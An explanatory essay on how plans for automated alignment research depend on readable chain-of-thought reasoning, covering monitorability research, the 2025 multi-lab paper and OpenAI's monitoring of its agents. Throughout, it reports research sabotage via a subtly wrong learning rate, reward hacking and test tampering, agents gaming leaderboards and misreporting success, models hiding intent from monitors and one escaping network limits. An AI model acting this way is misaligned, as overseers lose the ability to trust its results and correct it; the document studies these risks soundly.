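# How plans for automated alignment research depend on readable model reasoning

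## Automated alignment research and readable model reasoning

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to check whether they do. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand much of this work to their own models. This is awkward because a model whose own alignment nobody has fully established would help establish the alignment of the next one. Both companies therefore rely, among other safeguards, on people or other models being able to read the reasoning that current systems write out, in something close to ordinary language, before they answer or act.

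### Outcome training and the chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write at length before answering or acting. This working text is called the chain of thought, or CoT. It may contain trial calculations and abandoned attempts at a mathematics problem, or a plan for a programming task followed by remarks on each error message.

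Developers instil the habit mainly by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final result, and training makes the kinds of text that led to good results more probable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use the rule in its barest form: the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Write x for the problem, z for the chain of thought and y for the correct answer. Training then pushes up

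P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z),

the probability of the correct answer, summed over every chain of thought the model might write. The chain of thought enters only through its effect on the answer. A lucid derivation and a page of private shorthand earn the same reward if both end in the right number.

Because nobody grades the chain of thought itself, it can contain things that training would penalise in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity for safety, and also argues that sufficiently hard tasks force models to put some of their reasoning into text. But the lack of grading also means that nothing in the reward keeps the text in good English. It is mostly readable today because the models first learned from human writing. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of reasoning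 from OpenAI's GPT-5 in which "Ear illusions." is a complete line among scraps of punctuation. They also cite an experiment in which models performed considerably worse when such passages were deleted, so text that a person cannot understand may still be useful to the model.

In CoT monitoring, a person or another model (the monitor) reads a model's chain of thought, usually together with its actions, to spot misconduct. When an automated monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists what such a monitor looks for: reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), bugs inserted on purpose, obedience to malicious instructions hidden in data, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

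### What an automated alignment researcher does

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and writes up alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built several from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them work on ten known alignment failures. These included deception and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief.

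For each failure, four agents (models that act through software tools) surveyed the published literature, and five researcher agents then worked in parallel from the shared survey. Each researcher looked at what the others had tried, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its choice before it had any results. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. If the code passed, the agent trained a small target model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the score appeared on a shared leaderboard. The agent then started again in a fresh session, with only a memory file from its earlier attempts, and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

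The best methods reduced all ten failures and improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen. So the loop already works on problems that have a decent test.

### Why the results are hard to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether the work succeeded, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Much alignment research is fuzzy. Research that aims to make models more capable is comparatively crisp, because researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a very capable model would do harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance to find out. They rely instead on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about the model they care about,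 with no score to settle the question.

A single experiment can also go wrong for ordinary reasons that do not require bad intent. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, sorts the failures by cause. The agent may have used a different method from the original researchers, implemented a reasonable plan badly, made too few runs, stopped before running anything, or followed the right steps and misread the outcome. Some plainly misleading reports do not require bad intent either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that correctly diagnosed its own baseline (the result against which it compared its method) as broken, but did not make the one-line fix and still opened its abstract with the wrong claim. Another research agent, discussed in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), claimed success on all eight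 of its tasks though none of the successes had been verified.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods, which they acknowledge is far more than people could inspect by rerunning them. Spending half an hour on each would take one person about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, and half an hour is too short to repeat an experiment.

Besides ordinary errors, developers have to consider research sabotage, in which a model deliberately produces bad or misleading research, including by hiding underperformance. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, count as sabotage any deliberate action that leads an experiment to an incorrect main result. Examples include a planted bug, a weak design, selective reporting, or an experiment that tests a different question from the one stated. For now, sabotage is mostly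 a concern about future models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and found no sabotage. They add that their tests could have missed it if a model sabotages research only when highly confident of escaping notice.

### A worked example: the safety method that failed

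In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an agent to test a method for reducing sycophancy. The method is extra training on 2,000 conversations in which an assistant corrects a user's mistake. The target model gives in to false claims in 41% of test conversations before the training and 40% afterwards. The agent reports that the method does not work.

The code runs, and the table in the report matches the logged results exactly. But the agent set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a hundredth of the value that suits this method. The training therefore had little effect, and at a suitable learning rate the 41% would have dropped to 15%.

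Someone who reads only the report sees a reasonable question, a clear procedure and a negligible difference, and will probably rule out the method. The learning rate may well appear in an appendix, where a specialist might question it, but negative results get less scrutiny than surprising successes.

A second reader who also has the code can confirm that the experiment took place as described. If the learning rate looks odd, they can rerun the training with larger values and discover that the method works. But they would have to suspect this line among the hundreds of other choices in the program, and the number would look the same whether it was a typo, a default left over from another project, a cautious guess or a deliberate choice. Comparing the paper with the code, as Chen and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem either, because here the two agree. When Shenoy and colleagues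 gave auditors the report, code and activity logs of a human researcher's projects, but no record of the researcher's thinking, the auditors did not clearly beat chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

A third reader, who has the chain of thought, may find out why the agent chose that number. The agent may have written that the usual rate had damaged a small model in an earlier run, so a lower one seemed prudent. That would be an honest misjudgement, and the laboratory could correct it by rerunning the experiment. Or the agent may have written that so low a rate would leave the model unchanged, and that a clean negative result would end this line of work. In that case, the laboratory would also have to doubt everything else the same model has produced, including the results that looked fine.

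The reasoning may also not mention the learning rate, in which case the third reader knows little more than the second. A model can make a small choice without writing anything about it, so the omission is poor evidence that the model acted in good faith.

Something like the informative case occurred in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. After each run, a monitor reviewed the agents' full records, including their chains of thought, and the researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, a motive that can't be seen from the leaderboard score alone. One agent wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

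### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

How much the third reader gains depends on the quality of the text. Researchers describe that quality with three terms that are easy to confuse.

Legibility is how easily a human can follow the text of the reasoning, whether or not that text accurately reflects the model's computation. Under the definition in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a chain of thought can be legible even if it is confused or contains no information about the final output.

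Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Under a strict version set out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model's internal activity must encode the content of a reasoning step, and that encoding must help cause the output. In the invented case, the sentence about the damaged small model is legible, but it is faithful only if that consideration led to the low learning rate.

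Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from what it sees, whether a model is doing or about to do a given thing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that it depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a more capable monitor can learn more from the same text. It also depends on what the monitor is trying to find out, since a chain of thought may clearly show which files an agent intends to change without indicating why.

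A medical experiment shows that a chain of thought can have some of these properties and lack others. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had open models diagnose patients from a list of symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. They compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given characteristic in the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that it succeeded in 50 runs out of 100 with the patient's sex included and in 40 out of 100 without it. Then sex influenced at least 10 of the 50 successes, or a fifth. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, yet the chains of thought almost never included any mention of its influence. The researchers limited this count to answers that the model practically never gave when it had to respond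 without reasoning, so the text did not merely justify a conclusion already reached. Such a text can be readable in every line and still be unfaithful, because it omits something that influenced the answer. A monitor that relied on it to determine whether sex had played a part would usually be wrong.

Monitoring can also succeed when the faithfulness of a model's reasoning has not been verified. Li and colleagues gave a monitor 22 cases, in half of which a false claim of expert endorsement had swayed a model's answer. The monitor classified all 22 correctly, but so did a rule that used only the final answers, and seven attempts to locate the effect inside the model failed.

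*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important a reasoning step appears from its text with how much it influenced the answer. The text was a reasonable guide to a step's influence when the model's answer was wrong but a very poor one when the answer was right, which is a concern for research work.

All of this assumes that the model writes out its reasoning. In latent reasoning, a model works through multiple steps in its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to each token, without writing the steps out. Researchers are exploring architectures that do more of this, and a model built that way could choose the same bad learning rate without writing anything about the choice for a monitor to read.

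In its summary of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to appear in its reasoning. Anthropic adds that this might not be true of future models. What would the plans for automated alignment research lose if people and monitors could no longer read the reasoning?

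## The 2025 multi-lab paper on chain-of-thought monitorability

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, published in July 2025, 41 researchers explained why they thought readable reasoning was valuable and how developers might lose it. The first two authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Their co-authors worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Four experts who were not authors endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever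 of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic.

The authors wrote this position paper as individuals. It reports no new experiments, and it does not bind the companies that employed them, though the list of names can give that impression. One reader of the authors' forum post announcing the paper remarked that it created common knowledge of the danger but did not commit anyone to anything.

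The "opportunity" in the title was largely luck. According to the forum post, many people in AI safety seven years earlier expected advanced AI to consist of opaque agents that had learned by trial and error. In a talk on the paper, Korbak says it was far from clear that developers would instead build general-purpose agents from models that first learn human language and then learn to reason in it. He and his co-authors give two reasons to think a monitor can learn something from that reasoning.

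### Necessity: hard tasks force reasoning into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on what the layer below has produced, at the current position in the text and at every earlier one. Write h(l, t) for the vector that layer l produces at position t. Then

h(l, t) = f_l( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) ).

Results therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text. After the top layer, the model chooses a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next position. A result from an upper layer can influence lower layers later on only through these visible tokens.

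This limits how many sequential steps a model can do without writing. Suppose a model with 100 layers does one step per layer, and a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model can do 100 steps before it has to produce a token, so the calculation takes ten passes through the layers, and the model must write down an intermediate result at least nine times. A longer prompt does not help, because it adds no layers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a complicated intermediate result takes many tokens to write down.

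For sufficiently hard tasks, the chain of thought serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues infer that a model with a long and difficult plan will have to write parts of the plan there, where a monitor can see them.

On hard tasks, the transformer architecture forces a model to use tokens, but it doesn't force those tokens to be legible. Korbak's claim in his talk that transformers must use *legible* chain of thought for hard tasks is therefore too strong. A model could in principle write its intermediate results in a private code. We expect it not to because it learned to write from people during training.

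The argument also doesn't apply when a harmful act is easy. In the hypothetical sycophancy experiment described earlier, the agent ruined the result by typing one number, and a transformer's architecture would not require it to write out any reasoning first. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous acts need no written reasoning, but they argue that many of the severe harms people worry about today do need it, because a model that tried to escape its developer's control or carry out a cyberattack would have to plan over many steps in unfamiliar surroundings.

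Research sabotage varies in how much planning it requires. A model can choose a bad learning rate in a moment. Keeping up a false line of results for months, so that the experiments agree with one another and survive replication, takes a lot of planning, and in this case the necessity argument gives some reason to expect traces in the model's written reasoning.

Even on hard tasks, a model has to write down only what the task requires, which may not include its motive. In the medical experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the models needed their reasoning to reach the diagnosis but almost never mentioned that the patient's sex had influenced it. Korbak thinks that critics overstate the case for unfaithfulness because they concentrate on tasks that do not require a chain of thought, and he points to work from METR and Google DeepMind which suggests that faithfulness rises with difficulty. The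 medical result is hard to dismiss on those grounds. But a patient's sex is a much smaller omission than a plan to deceive the laboratory over several weeks, so the result does not refute the argument about long plans.

### Propensity: models write down more than they must

Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This second reason is an observation about existing models that no theorem supports, but it covers some of the short, easy acts that the first reason leaves out. In his talk, Korbak quoted reasoning models whose text revealed misbehaviour such as reward hacking. Balesni and others had already used the chain of thought to find that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, often identified alignment tests as tests. This is useful to know even when the model does nothing wrong, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves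 elsewhere if it has identified the test.

Models are often poor at keeping things out of their reasoning when asked. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning. The model used the word, noticed its mistake, and then used it four more times. Failing to avoid a word on request is some evidence that a model would also fail to hide a plan, though the tasks differ and a model might have had far more practice at one than the other.

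Commenters on the forum post argued sharply over whether to expect this habit to be informative. One reader objected that training puts practically no pressure on the chain of thought to record the model's thinking accurately, only to be useful for the final answer. A co-author of the paper replied that training doesn't reward good grammar in the chain of thought either, yet models mostly write grammatically. The objector answered that developers do train ordinary outputs to be grammatical, and this carries over to the chain of thought, but nobody trains any output to report the model's internal state. Another participant posted a passage of reasoning from an OpenAI model in which the grammar had largely broken down.

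Argument alone can't settle this, because a model's propensity to reason aloud depends on how developers trained it, and the next training run may change it. The same co-author cared much more about the necessity argument, and thought monitoring would still deserve study, though with less optimism, if developers directly trained the reasoning text to look harmless. That priority is awkward for automated alignment research. Much of the sabotage that a laboratory would find hardest to catch consists of small choices in an otherwise sound experiment, and a monitor has to rely mainly on propensity to detect them.

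### How developers could lose monitorability

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which chain-of-thought monitorability could be lost. The mildest is that the chain of thought may drift further from ordinary English as developers scale up outcome-based training, which does not reward readable text. They say that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

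Developers could also put direct pressure on the chain of thought by rewarding reasoning that looks good. They might want it to be shorter, more pleasant to read, or free of alarming thoughts. A participant in the forum discussion explained how the last of these could happen. Suppose a company keeps finding that its models scheme in their reasoning and that some of this scheming leads to bad behaviour. Penalising such thoughts during training will reduce the rate of bad behaviour in use, so the company will be under commercial pressure to do it. But a model can also avoid the penalty by omitting the thought and still acting on it. Korbak cites an experiment by his co-author Bowen Baker at OpenAI, in which using a chain-of-thought monitor as a source of reward compromised monitorability.

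This was a change from what some of the same companies had recommended earlier. In 2023 OpenAI researchers argued that rewarding a model for each good step of reasoning was inherently safer than rewarding it for the outcome, and Anthropic had expressed a similar preference. Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how widely people had held that view, but the reason for dropping it is fairly clear, since grading the steps teaches the model what the grader likes to read. The remedies for drift and direct pressure conflict, because reasoning text that developers leave alone may become unreadable, while training it to stay readable may teach the model to write for an audience.

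Training can put indirect pressure on the chain of thought even when a developer keeps it out of the reward. The same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training that makes the answers more agreeable may make the reasoning more agreeable too. The paper also describes a less direct route, through the people who rate a model's outputs. If they can see the model's reasoning, it may affect their ratings. A developer who trains a reward model on those ratings passes on the raters' preferences about reasoning, even though the reward model never reads a chain of thought.

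The objector in the forum thought the paper treated this as a minor possibility when it was already a large effect. A user can get Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, or Google's Gemini to reason in emoji. Neither helps with the answer, so training models to obey instructions in their ordinary outputs seems to affect their reasoning too. Another participant cited DeepSeek's R1 as counterevidence. When asked to write the word "think" twenty times and nothing else, R1 was likely to reason for more than a minute, while an ordinary DeepSeek model just complied. On this account, outcome training does make the reasoning less like normal output, but doesn't fully separate the two.

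The last way monitorability could be lost is through a change of architecture, which Korbak calls "probably most worrying". Drift and training pressure make the text a less reliable guide to the model's reasoning, but they don't change the limit on how much a transformer can compute between tokens. Latent-reasoning architectures relax that limit. The paper cites early work on models that reason in a continuous internal space and on recurrent-depth models, or looped transformers, which pass the same internal state through some of their layers more than once before producing a token.

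If the 100-layer model in the earlier example passes through all its layers twice per token, it can do 200 steps before it has to write anything down, so a 1,000-step calculation requires four intermediate results instead of nine. With ten passes per token, it requires none. Real models do not divide their work so neatly, but the necessity argument gradually weakens as the number of passes grows, and there is no obvious point at which a developer would have to stop adding them.

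Korbak and Pachocki later helped write *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

### What the paper asks of developers and researchers

The paper recommends that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in their system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and consider the results when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. If a model's monitorability falls during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version or restrict what the later one may do. These recommendations are modest. The paper lets developers decide how much weight to give monitorability, sets no minimum score, and does not recommend that anyone forgo latent reasoning.

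Korbak explains that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, while measuring monitorability and using the measurements seem to have no significant drawback. That probably helped 41 people from competing organisations to agree. But a company could follow every recommendation and still release a model that is much harder to monitor than the last one, provided it measured and reported the decline. The industry took up the requests in roughly this form. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends research, measurement standards and the use of monitorability as a metric in deployment decisions in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). OpenAI began to report a related measure with GPT-5.4, CoT controllability, which is how well a model can alter its written reasoning on request while still doing the task.

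"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that researchers study how to measure monitorability, which kinds of training damage it and whether other kinds could improve it. It also recommends testing monitors against models that try to evade them and looking for ways to monitor models that reason in latent space.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warns against unconditionally preserving monitorability in its present form. Researchers may find that they can make a model safer by intervening on its reasoning, and a blanket rule against touching the text would prevent that. This warning is in some tension with the one about direct pressure, which the paper addresses only by calling for more research.

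### Near-term claims, and none for superintelligence

Korbak and colleagues present monitoring as an addition to other safety methods. They accept that it will miss some misconduct and hope that several layers of oversight will fail in different cases. For example, if a chain-of-thought monitor misses 20% of sabotage attempts and a code review misses 30%, 6% of attempts get past both when the misses are independent. If every attempt that escapes the monitor also escapes the code review, 20% get past both, the same as with the monitor alone.

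In the forum post, the authors describe preserving monitorability as a medium-term measure. They hope a longer period of readable reasoning will let researchers do more science on capable models and practise safety techniques while the problem is still relatively easy. They also hope it will let developers get more useful work out of models that may be misaligned. This last aim is close to AI control, which seeks safe, useful work from a model while assuming it may be misaligned, and the UK AI Security Institute lists the paper under its control research.

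"Chain of Thought Monitorability" makes no such claim for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says monitoring might fail there even if the system somehow still reasoned in English. A reader might follow every sentence of the reasoning and still not be able to judge where it led.

The medium term may matter most for automated alignment research. One participant in the forum discussion argued that it would matter a great deal if the loss of readable reasoning could be delayed until AI systems could safely automate large parts of safety research. The participant thought that much of this research would require models able to do tasks of about 100 hours, which trends at the time suggested would arrive between 2027 and 2030. If that is right, readable reasoning has to last only until AI systems have helped to produce something better. But the argument depends on models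 reaching this ability before their reasoning stops being readable. The same progress that makes them capable of 100-hour research tasks may also let them do more of the work without writing anything, so readable reasoning could be lost just as it became useful for this purpose.

### Co-authors on opposite sides in 2026

The 2025 agreement did not extend to how much loss of monitorability was acceptable. This became clear in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the paper, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Pachocki, another co-author, answered that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth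 of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that the model used recurrence. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes an essay in which he wrote, about monitoring in general, that the ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

Both positions are compatible with the paper, which asked developers to consider monitorability but did not say what they should conclude. Three of its co-authors, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had joined OpenAI by 2026, and the company dismissed them around the start of October. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three disputed this, and Korbak said he believed the reason was his warnings about the loss of monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. In an open letter, they went further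 than the paper and wrote that while companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. OpenAI's research leaders replied, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that they agreed on the need for an industry-wide commitment to preserve monitorability, including from OpenAI. They did not say that OpenAI would stop such developments in the meantime.

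## OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher

OpenAI set out to automate alignment research before it had released a reasoning model. In 2023 it formed a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company hoped many copies of it could then work on the harder problem of aligning AI far more capable than people.

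Both leaders left in May 2024 and the team disbanded, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company. It kept the goal as part of a larger one. In October 2025 Pachocki, the chief scientist, said OpenAI expected to have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information.

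On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of its progress. One is a report on how its researchers use AI agents. The other is an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which Pachocki (2026) explains why the company is building an automated researcher and how it hopes to keep such a system in check.

### The research intern and its successor

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target. It uses "research intern" to mean a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and most of its published figures show how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points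 out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome. That is a sensible way to measure productivity, but much alignment research is fuzzy in the sense that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so OpenAI's count would tend to exclude it.

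OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In 2023, OpenAI described a separate system for alignment. It no longer does, and now writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

Pachocki gives a historical reason to expect this. Progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress in AI. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made early AI assistants usable, and CoT monitoring, which required reasoning models. But he also observes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If that holds for research skills, an automated researcher may become good at raising benchmark scores well before it can judge whether the results of an alignment experiment support the apparent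 conclusion.

Both documents connect the plan to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors. Pachocki believes that OpenAI must work towards this to stay at the frontier, and that powerful, aligned AI will be necessary to defend against dangerous AI. Still, he would rather combine work on alignment and monitoring with coordinated slowdowns than have researchers collectively speed up. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely.

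For now, people at OpenAI choose what to work on and which ideas and results to follow up, and they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Pachocki wants to build the automated researcher, iterate with it on the alignment problem and find ways to keep people involved. How to keep them involved is still a research problem, because people can keep the formal right to decide long after they can no longer evaluate what they are deciding.

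### The bet on monitoring

Pachocki's case for monitoring begins with the weaknesses of the two main ways to train a model to behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour directly, usually by having another model compare each action with a written specification. This works on average, but the model still has to generalise to situations that training did not cover. Developers can also build on what a model learned from human writing, for example by training it on data chosen to encourage aligned behaviour. But under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives, the model may learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves them.

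With either method, the developer cannot be sure how the model will act in new situations. There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki thinks OpenAI is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, researchers have to learn how a model generalises by observing it. Pachocki considers the ability to do this arguably more important than the alignment techniques themselves, and writes that OpenAI's "primary bet here has been chain-of-thought monitoring".

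OpenAI is therefore betting on readable reasoning in two parts of its plan. It would use CoT monitoring to check whether the automated researcher is behaving well. If the researcher then invents a new alignment technique, someone has to test whether a model trained with it behaves well in unfamiliar situations, and CoT monitoring is again the main tool. If the reasoning of OpenAI's models became uninformative, the company would find it harder both to trust its researcher and to test the techniques it invented.

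Suppose an agent must make a faulty program pass its tests, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise. Honest repair works 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average. Tampering with the tests always works, so it earns 1, whether or not the agent first writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning, a phrase that OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) quotes from a real case. Training in this example favours tampering, but it doesn't reward the agent for leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

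If the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the chain of thought, open tampering earns 0.5, which is still more than honest repair. Tampering without mentioning it earns the full 1. A penalty of 0.9 would make open tampering worse than honest work, but silent tampering would still earn the most. This is why OpenAI leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Its 2025 experiments were consistent with this example, since penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. The company recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought.

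OpenAI also contrasts reasoning models with older chat models asked to "think step by step". A chat model's steps are part of its answer, so they have to be as helpful and harmless as the rest. A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning that its chain of thought is private and that it won't be punished for what it thinks there. OpenAI hopes a monitor can read the chain of thought without the model learning to write for the monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who did most of this work at OpenAI, add that the text may reveal a model's goals and its reasons for acting, which are often unclear from its actions and answers alone.

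Pachocki claims only that a model has no *direct* incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its chain of thought, which leaves room for the indirect pressures that Korbak and colleagues described. He also accepts that misaligned tendencies that do not depend on the chain of thought may not appear in it. OpenAI can hope to "monitor exactly the capability increase from reasoning".

Monitoring can only be relied on to catch harmful plans that the model can't work out without writing. If a model can do ten-minute tasks without written reasoning and ten-hour tasks with it, it has to write out a plan that needs hours of thought, but not one that needs five minutes. If the next model can do an hour's work silently, a monitor can no longer count on seeing plans that take between ten minutes and an hour, even if the text reflects the model's reasoning as faithfully as before. Pachocki reports that models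 are getting much smarter without written reasoning, which is one of his reasons for thinking that monitoring is becoming less effective.

Schulz (2025), of Meridian Research, had already used the same idea to outline a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and then that monitoring can detect any that the chain of thought adds.

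### Why o1-preview hid its reasoning

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model. Pachocki writes that the company did this to protect the reasoning from supervision in the long run. Unsupervised reasoning may contain things that break the company's content policies. If customers read it, they will complain, and the obvious remedy is to train the model to make its reasoning more presentable. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean up the reasoning for users, so that nobody has to train the original model to do it.

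OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hide the text, which was to make distillation harder. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. Pachocki calls this reason secondary and says that preserving monitorability has explicitly been the bigger priority. Outsiders can do little to check this, since either motive would lead to the same product. Hiding the text also makes the plan harder to verify, because people outside the company cannot routinely read the evidence it relies on.

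OpenAI has since tried not to base training rewards on models' chains of thought, but it has accidentally done so in some runs.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's researchers already delegate work to Codex, the company's coding agent, so the monitoring of internal Codex sessions is the closest existing practice to monitoring an automated researcher. OpenAI described its current monitoring system on 29 October 2026. For much of the traffic it covers, the first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, internal Codex sessions and frontier reinforcement learning runs skip these probes and go straight to a reviewer model.

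The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

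In the setting closest to automated research, the first check is a model reading text. Most of the published evidence that the system works involves a different kind of misconduct. In September 2026, a model in training used a gap in its network restrictions to reach the internet. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, its monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

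These were break-ins and escapes, which leave traces in commands and network traffic. A misleading experiment may involve no forbidden access. The reviewer does look for deception, which would include such an experiment, but it would have to recognise that a plausible choice of data or learning rate was deceptive. The system might do this well, but catching an escape in 15 minutes is weak evidence that it does.

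Long projects add a further difficulty because each step may look reasonable on its own. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when employees tried a model trained for long-running tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories (the full sequence of what a model does) before restoring limited access.

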